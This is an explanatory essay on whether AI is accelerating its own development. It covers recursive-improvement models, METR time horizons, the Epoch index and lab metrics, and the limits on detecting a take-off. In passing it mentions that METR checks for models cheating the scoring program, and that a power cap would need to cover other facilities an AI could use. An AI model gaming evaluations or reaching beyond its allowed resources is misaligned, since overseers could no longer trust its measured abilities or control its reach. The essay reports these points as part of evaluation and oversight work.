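The gain in each round matters surprisingly little to whether there is a singularity. Suppose the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. These times shrink slightly faster and add up to about 101 months, at which point A is infinite. But after the first million rounds, A has risen by only about 14. We can use Ord's theorem to determine whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time, which is a different question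 from whether it becomes dangerously steep along the way.

It also shows that the doubling time can shrink toward zero without a singularity. This happens if each round takes six months, but the first doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 16, and so on. There is no singularity because only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period. Ord argues that super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case once the model includes realistic rounds.

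In Solomonoff's model, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The first takes 2 years, so speed reaches infinity at year 4. The table compares this model with a version in which no doubling can take less than 3 months.

| Month | Computer speed, no minimum | Computer speed, 3-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
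| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | no value | 512 |
| 120 | no value | about 540 million |

The two versions are identical until month 45. After that, speed in the second version doubles every 3 months, which is ordinary exponential growth at eight times the initial rate. Without AI, speed would have doubled every 2 years and reached 32 in month 120. If the minimum doubling time were one month rather than three, speed would eventually grow 4,096-fold a year instead of 16-fold.

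Three months is a reasonable choice because Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take that long or longer. AI might shorten these runs by making training more efficient, and companies can keep improving an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Nobody has direct evidence of the limits of either method.

Ord thinks every loop in which AI improves AI has a minimum cycle time. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the ordinary software that connects it to tools and manages its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects the gains from such quick loops to run out if nothing else improves.

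He describes a likely explosion in four phases:

- Human researchers drive ordinary exponential growth.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so growth becomes super-exponential.
- The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
- AI capability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens into an S.

The third phase assumes that each round raises A by the same percentage. The ceiling in the fourth phase might come from physics or from more ordinary limits, such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the greatest possible intelligence. Ord also thinks that a constant tenfold speed-up, which would not change the shape of the curve, would bring many of the same risks as an explosion.

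### A delay before new systems help

Li and colleagues obtain a related result by adding a delay to the standard model. In their version, the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current software, but the systems doing the research date from a fixed time earlier, because each improvement takes that long to deploy. Any such delay, however short, eliminates the singularity for every value of r.

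To see why, suppose the delay is three months. The AI systems that will do the research during the next three months already exist, and their capability is finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of every later three-month period.

Growth still accelerates if r is above 1. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had become a thousand times better than at the start would be about a million times better 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times better 6.4 months after that. This is faster than Ord's third phase, because the percentage improvement in each round grows with the workforce instead of staying constant. If part of the loop had no delay, for instance because agents could install faster code the moment they wrote it, the proof would no longer apply.

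Li and colleagues also consider companies that move AI researchers away from making AI more capable, perhaps to work on safety. In this model, moving a constant share only postpones the blow-up. If half of the workforce always did something else, the blow-up would come after about 50 months instead of 19. To turn the singularity into exponential growth, a company would have to move a larger share as AI improved and made research more productive. The share would have to be 47% when AI was ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it was a thousand times as good.

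### Is the loop strong enough now?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a more general condition that covers the present, when people and AI systems share the work. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any increase in human researchers or computing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. The delayed growth just described would not count as an intelligence explosion by that definition, though it would easily meet Chan and colleagues' definition.

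The loop has three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths exceeds 1.

The first link is a returns ratio like r, except that research effort now includes computing as well as people. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of staff and chips, so Cunningham and colleagues put this link at 1. For the second, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into a single score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or a strength of 6.5 in their units. For AI to run away, the third link must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more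 productive.

They estimate the actual gain from two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic published a survey with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which its staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. To reach that threshold, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

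Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. On these figures, the loop is not close to sustaining itself.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from well below a tripling each year to a tenfold gain. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs only tripled, the first link is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. So the finding that the loop is still too weak depends on a growth rate that researchers outside the companies can't measure well.

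The gain per point may also have risen recently above the 9% average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. Those figures are hypothetical, but a recent increase is plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the third link is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. I think their calculation is a useful list of what companies should measure, but only weak evidence that the loop remains below the threshold.

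### Compute, data and experiments

Any of these links could weaken as AI improves. Computing power, or "compute", is perhaps the most serious constraint, because researchers need it to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model.

If an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, researchers have to test it at nearly full size. A company with enough chips for ten such tests a year would get only ten results a year, even with a million AI researchers. Better algorithms alone would not solve this, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion looks impossible if the compute needed for experiments must grow in line with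 the largest training runs. It is unclear whether it must, because researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions.

Some algorithms may also help only when there is enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A represents algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect without more compute. Past algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, as this idea would predict. But this may only be because researchers expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. If so, they might have found other methods had the supply of compute been fixed.

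Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, treat electricity, cooling and memory bandwidth as similar limits on improvement. They suggest that operators could rule out runaway growth by capping a facility's power. Such a cap would work only if it also covered any other facilities the AI could use.

The supply of data is another possible limit. Text from the internet is likely to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can instead generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This partly works for AI research, since a test can show whether a program trains a model faster. It works less well in biology, where the answer may have to come from a slow or expensive experiment.

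For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The loop needs AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at running a company or designing a drug. Algorithms could improve ever faster while the abilities that matter most to the economy kept improving at their old pace. Even the narrow acceleration might be brief. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, so AI could progress rapidly on such problems and then run out of them.

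More capable AI could relax some of these limits by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson and colleagues modelled research on software and hardware together, and found that sufficiently fast automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks were hard to automate. However, each round of hardware improvement takes much longer than a round of software improvement because it requires building factories.

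## How is the acceleration of AI progress measured, and what do the measurements show?

If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should be getting faster, and the data should eventually show it. Discussions often confuse three quantities: the level of capability (what the best AI system can do today), the rate (how fast that level is rising), and acceleration (an increase in the rate itself).

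Suppose the best system can do one-hour tasks this year, four-hour tasks next year and sixteen-hour tasks the year after. The level has risen a lot, but the rate has stayed at fourfold a year, so progress has not accelerated. If the following year brings an eightfold gain, it has. If every later year also brings an eightfold gain, progress accelerated once and then continued at a higher speed. An intelligence explosion would need the multiple to keep rising. (As with chess ratings, another scale could give another answer.)

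### How METR builds its time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. An AI model then tries each task six times, and staff check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

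p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and a sixteenth if b is ½.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that had a horizon of a little over two hours at the time, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

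The human times are also for people new to the project, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time. The tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, unlike most office work.

### Three doubling times from one table

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170. It reported a different doubling time for each starting year. The table shows the horizon each doubling time would imply one year after Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with a 320-minute horizon.

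| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

In eight-hour days, these forecasts range from about two and a half days to nearly twelve, all from the same data.

A single change of speed could produce the falling doubling times in the second column, so they don't show that the doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, if something doubles every eight months for five years and then every three months for two years, its average doubling time is 5.4 months over all seven years, 3.8 months over the last three and 3 months over the last two.

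METR has tested more directly whether the doubling time shrinks continuously. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the time horizons much better than a hyperbolic one. That test is now rather dated, since it covers none of the models that might have contributed much to AI research.

Changing the test tasks can also make AI progress appear to speed up. For models since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on METR's old tasks and every 131 days on its new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

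The difficulty of tasks for AI also seems to rise unevenly with their length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

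The best models passed through that easy range between 2023 and early 2025. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 2.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes after another nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months. Part of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from the easy range, though the margins of error on all three horizons are wide.

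The doubling time has also held up well against errors in the human task times. METR treats these times as exactly known, even when they are based on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, allowed for uncertainty in the times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted.

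It makes sense that the rate is more reliable than the level, because if every horizon is too low by the same factor, correcting the error moves the whole line up without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For instance, METR may have found more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

### Where the tasks run out

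In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A larger problem appeared in May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond them, where there are no tasks to test it on. A few lucky or unlucky runs can then move the estimate by many hours. In June, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described them as not robust either. An acceleration during 2026 would have been hard to measure because it would have appeared in the range that the tasks no longer covered.

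METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but performance on tasks that call for judgement lags behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

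Research needs judgement as well as the ability to do tasks that a program can check, so a time horizon for checkable tasks may overstate how fast AI is improving as a researcher. A similar curve for judgement would be hard to draw, because questions of judgement often have no agreed answer and sometimes can't be settled quickly.

### An index with one bend in it

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined score that Cunningham and colleagues used, avoids some of these problems. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each test by finding the values that best fit all the results. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models' results connect the tests they did take. This is useful because the tests that challenged GPT-4 are now far too easy. On this scale GPT-4 scores about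 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167.

Epoch fitted two straight lines to the best scores over time, and the fit was best when the second line began in April 2024. After that, the best score rose about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of roughly 8.

Progress has stayed near that speed. Epoch's later calculation, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, or about 16 points a year. The pace seems to have increased once and then held steady. A fit with a single break cannot reveal a second one, but the more recent scores show little sign of one.

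METR's time horizon shows a similar trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of progress above trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons on hacking tasks. Late in 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and by May 2026 the newest models were above that trend. It also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. But hacking is unusually suitable for training because a program can check whether a break-in worked. Faster progress in hacking could therefore come from companies training harder on such tasks, without faster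 progress in general.

### Gauges that date the change differently

Revenue is an attractive measure because customers pay only for products they believe are worth the money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

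This apparent steady acceleration can occur without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moves toward tenfold even if both companies keep growing at their old rates. The same can happen to any average of fast and slow parts, including an average of tests.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, the log-perplexity of its models. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure, but that it improves greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

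So the perplexity figures show the change in 2026, about two years after the bend in Epoch's index. Both could be right, because most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning methods and other later-stage training, which perplexity doesn't measure. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the series may be a measurement artefact. Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that split text into pieces differently.

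### What the laboratories count

AI companies have data that outsiders lack, but much of it describes how they work rather than how fast they get results. Anthropic, for instance, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. This share cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off soon regardless of how fast research moves. It was in the low single digits before February 2025, and Anthropic's progress probably did not speed up by a similar factor.

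The bottleneck problem that Thorstad raises also applies to coding. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, discusses a case in which other work used to take half of a researcher's time, so useful code can at most double. If output rises by more than that, the bottleneck is looser than assumed, or the researchers are producing a lot of code they don't need.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research, including work beyond coding, Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index doesn't measure how fast research is moving, because a project that Claude leads may take as long as it would have before.

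OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the source of the widely quoted figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As the newsletter The Rundown AI explains, OpenAI adds up how long its agents run and divides by eight hours. The figure therefore measures running time, although Fortune (2026) described it as "more than three days of research output". An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug still adds one workday. A new model that does the same job in half the time adds half as much, so better agents could lower the number.

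Li and colleagues write that the 3.1 figure is an operational indicator and cannot be used as a measure of effective research labour in their model of runaway growth. The figure also rose while OpenAI was adding computing power, which makes the cause of the rise hard to identify. According to Gear Live (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest.

OpenAI's success rates are more informative. Its second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The results vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

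Spending on agents is rising much faster than success. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. The increase shows that researchers want the agents, and perhaps that each further improvement takes more of them. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep these agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

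Surveys of this sort are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and learned little from the company's staff survey, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers. People may be good at noticing that a task took an hour instead of a day, but they are probably much worse at estimating what the whole company would have achieved without AI.

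### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important new measurement is a direct estimate of acceleration by four METR researchers, who worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to staff and to data on unreleased models. METR published their conclusions in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found informative.

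The company's scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

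METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, a figure it considers very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

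In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company was progressing perhaps twice as fast. If both figures were right, most of the individual gains were not speeding up the company's overall progress. METR thought it more likely that the polls were weak evidence.

The 1.9 figure could mislead in two obvious ways. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge either problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*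 (2026). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

### Naam's objection and the best reply

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI has become much more capable, but he doubts that progress keeps accelerating. In his November essay, he looks at the work AI does inside companies rather than benchmarks. By his calculation, the 80% time horizon on real research tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the ECI and METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

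Some of this gap arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert may work up to ten times as fast. Real assignments are also vaguer than test questions. But the size of the gap doesn't show how fast the horizon is growing. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend.

He also doubts that Anthropic's acceleration is good evidence about AI as a whole. Part of it came from catching up with the leaders, which a company can do even if the frontier isn't moving any faster. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because companies also spend money on experiments and staff.

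The best reply is that public models lag behind the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise an unchanged rate, but he argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's newer internal models are included. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an estimate of 1.7 times for the acceleration. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it covered those internal models. Two estimates with such wide margins can't show that the rate is still rising, but they make it harder to say that nothing has changed since 2024.

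The growth in OpenAI's own figures also depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to OpenAI's two percentages for March, and another to its two for October, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, not far from the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

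This calculation is rough, with only two points per curve, but it suggests why the two sides see the same company so differently. Agents improved most on long tasks they used to fail, and much less in reliability on short ones. The 50% horizon may matter more to a researcher who can run ten attempts and keep the best, while work that nobody checks depends on the 80% horizon or a much stricter one.

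Epoch's index should help settle the disagreement over Anthropic. If the leading public models had been improving by about 15 points a year and the whole frontier now improved 1.9 times as fast, the index would rise by about 28 points a year once the internal models were released. Up to September 2026, it was still rising by about 16 points a year.

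## Why is a turning point harder to locate than a speed-up?

Epoch AI could date a speed-up to April 2024 from its index scores alone. Dating a take-off also requires evidence that the faster growth sustains itself. Growth may stay faster for a year or a century, and the scores recorded up to the speed-up don't show which.

### A knee that moves with the chart

Many people look for the take-off in the shape of the growth curve. Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts almost unnoticed, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) quotes this passage and objects that exponential curves have no knee.

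Suppose something doubles every year and is plotted on a chart with the latest value at the top. The curve passes half the chart's height one year before the right edge, and a tenth about 3.3 years before. Below a tenth, the line is hard to tell from the axis, so growth seems to take off at about that point. If the chart ends at the start of 2010, the take-off seems to come in September 2006. If the same growth continues and the chart ends at the start of 2030, the take-off seems to come in September 2026. The steep climb from 2006 to 2010 now looks flat, because the 2010 value is about a millionth of the chart's height.

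No date on an exponential curve such as 2^t stands out as a turning point, because 2^(t+s) equals 2^s × 2^t. Moving the curve s years to the left has the same effect as multiplying every value by a constant, so any stretch looks like any other of the same length once the vertical axis is rescaled. On a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line, and the apparent knee disappears.

On a linear chart, a curve that doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's 80% time horizon, reaches a tenth of its final height about 13 months before the right edge. As long as that pace lasts, anyone who looks at an up-to-date chart will conclude that AI took off about a year ago.

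A hyperbola has one special date, when it reaches infinity, but its visible knee also moves depending on where the chart ends. For example, if a quantity equals 1 divided by the years remaining until that date, a chart ending ten years before the date shows the curve passing a tenth of the chart's height 100 years before the date. On a chart ending one year before the date, the curve passes a tenth of the height ten years before it.

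The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar point about Kurzweil's charts on his blog, The Technium, arguing that an exponential will always appear to shoot up to infinity "just about now". Kelly also cites the journalist Kevin Drum, who extended Kurzweil's chart of milestones to the present. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil calls this extension invalid because the chart's time axis is logarithmic, and a straight line can be extended only when that axis is linear.

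Kurzweil defends the idea of a knee in the curve with the example of the Internet. He accepts that its growth looks the same at every stage, but points out that going from 10 million connected computers to 80 million had far greater consequences than the earlier doublings. He is surely right, but the turning point then depends on what people can do with a network of a given size, which the curve alone doesn't show. A few million computers might be enough for scientists to exchange papers, while a bank that wants to close its branches needs nearly all its customers online. These consequences arrive at different times, so anyone dating the turning point has to choose which one to count.

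An S-curve offers firmer reference points. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) places the knee no later than the point where the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. But if the true ceiling is ten times the estimate, the latest date for the knee is more than three doublings later.

### Speeding up on one scale, slowing down on another

The choice of scale can make progress in chess look linear or exponential, and it can also turn a speed-up into a slowdown. The Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If a program gains 400 Elo points in its first year, 300 in its second and 200 in its third, its progress is slowing down on the Elo scale. But its strength rises from 1 to 10, then to 56, then to 178, so it gains more strength each year than the year before.

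Ord notes that people rarely discuss which scale is the natural one for AI, and that there may be no correct answer. Without one, claims that progress is "accelerating" or "super-exponential" are incomplete. For example, e^(t²) eventually outgrows every exponential, but its logarithm, t², grows more slowly than an exponential.

Some properties survive a change of scale. A rescaling that preserves order doesn't change which of two systems scores higher, or the date on which one overtook the other. Ord shows that singular growth is also fairly robust. If a quantity passes every number before some date, so does its logarithm, although much more slowly. He calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If two measures are similar, either both have a singularity on the same date or neither has one.

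Some measures differ in this respect. One measure from the first section is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. The table shows a system whose share of correct answers rises by two percentage points a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
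| 5 | 100% | no value |

The middle column is a straight line and the right-hand column is a perfect hyperbola, with a singularity in month 5.

Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics for this. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole that contained a mathematical singularity at its edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates he had used and that nothing becomes infinite there. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

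METR's time horizon resembles the average time between mistakes, so it could in principle become infinite while the system's abilities remained limited. A system with an infinite horizon would perfectly complete the kinds of task in METR's collection, however long they were. It might still learn slowly from experience or have few original ideas, and another system might do much harder work with much less computing power.

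Ord has a similar worry about measures of computing efficiency. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might not help much in fields where nobody can automatically check whether an answer is good. AI could therefore still be worse than people at some kinds of work after a singularity in efficiency.

### The missing end of the record

Even a perfect measure would only provide data up to the present. In the 30-month example, the curve that goes to infinity was slightly below the exponential after three months. More data would have separated the two curves, but Ord identifies a problem that no finite amount of data can solve.

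Suppose an observer has watched the first ten doublings of the 30-month curve, each of which took 20% less time than the one before. If the pattern continues, all the remaining doublings together take about 3.2 months. If doubling times stop shrinking after the tenth, the time they take has no finite total. The ten observed doublings fit both futures. Ten equal doublings would be just as inconclusive, because the eleventh might be the first to take less time.

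The usual way around this is to assume an equation, and economists' models often use the one from the first section, in which any steady increase in the percentage growth rate leads to infinity. But Ord gives the example of a score that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the score grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting value after one year and about 3 trillion times after two, but it would never become infinite.

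Nobody living through those two years would care much that the curve never reached infinity. But a forecaster who had fitted a hyperbola to it would have predicted a singularity on a date when nothing special happened.

Ord still thinks measurements have some value. If a 1% rise in AI capability raises the speed of progress by more than 1%, that is some evidence for an explosion, and a smaller effect is some evidence against one. He would also look at how this effect is changing and how short a round of improvement could become. But near the border between an explosion and no explosion, small differences lead to completely different futures, and the available measures of AI are rough.

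One recent estimate puts AI progress almost exactly on the border of self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two ways in which AI helps AI research. More capable AI can take over more of the tasks, and more efficient AI gets more done per unit of computing on tasks it already does. In this model, acceleration sustains itself without more chips or staff only if each improves fast enough, however fast the other improves. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is on the "knife-edge". Across many runs of the model, with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty, acceleration sustained itself in 49%.

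That result is almost as uninformative as a coin toss, but it does identify where the ignorance lies. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. (Interactions between inputs presumably account for the rest.)

### How long a perfect observer would need

Even if the equation is known and progress is accelerating, an observer needs time to notice, because progress is irregular and a few quick successes may be luck. Li and colleagues calculated how long this takes under conditions chosen to favour the observer.

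In the model, progress consists of separate improvements of equal size, and the wait for the next one is random. If progress is steady, the average wait stays the same. If progress is accelerating, each improvement shortens the average wait by a fixed percentage. The observer sees each improvement as it happens and knows both the average wait at the start and what that percentage would be. After a set number of improvements, the observer decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong in either case.

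Li and colleagues applied this test to the feedback loop with r at about 1.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The table shows the time left between the observer's decision and the date when the formula reaches infinity, assuming that progress is in fact accelerating.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Average time left | 90% range for time left |
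|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.28 months | 0.08 to 0.64 months |

With 1% improvements, the first wait averages about two days, and each improvement shortens the average wait by only 0.4%, too small a change to notice from one wait to the next. After 130 improvements, the average wait is about 40% shorter than at the start, and there are enough waits on record to detect the change.

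When each improvement is a doubling, it shortens the average wait by 24%. The first wait averages 4.5 months, but a single wait can easily be half or twice the average by chance, so the observer needs nine doublings to detect the speed-up. By then, progress is more than eleven times as fast as at the start.

The last few waits between improvements provide most of the evidence, because they differ most from what steady progress would produce. This helps explain why the observer can decide sooner when improvements are smaller. When improvements are already very small and each is made an eighth of the size, the observer needs about four times as many, but they arrive about eight times as often, so the decision comes in roughly half the time.

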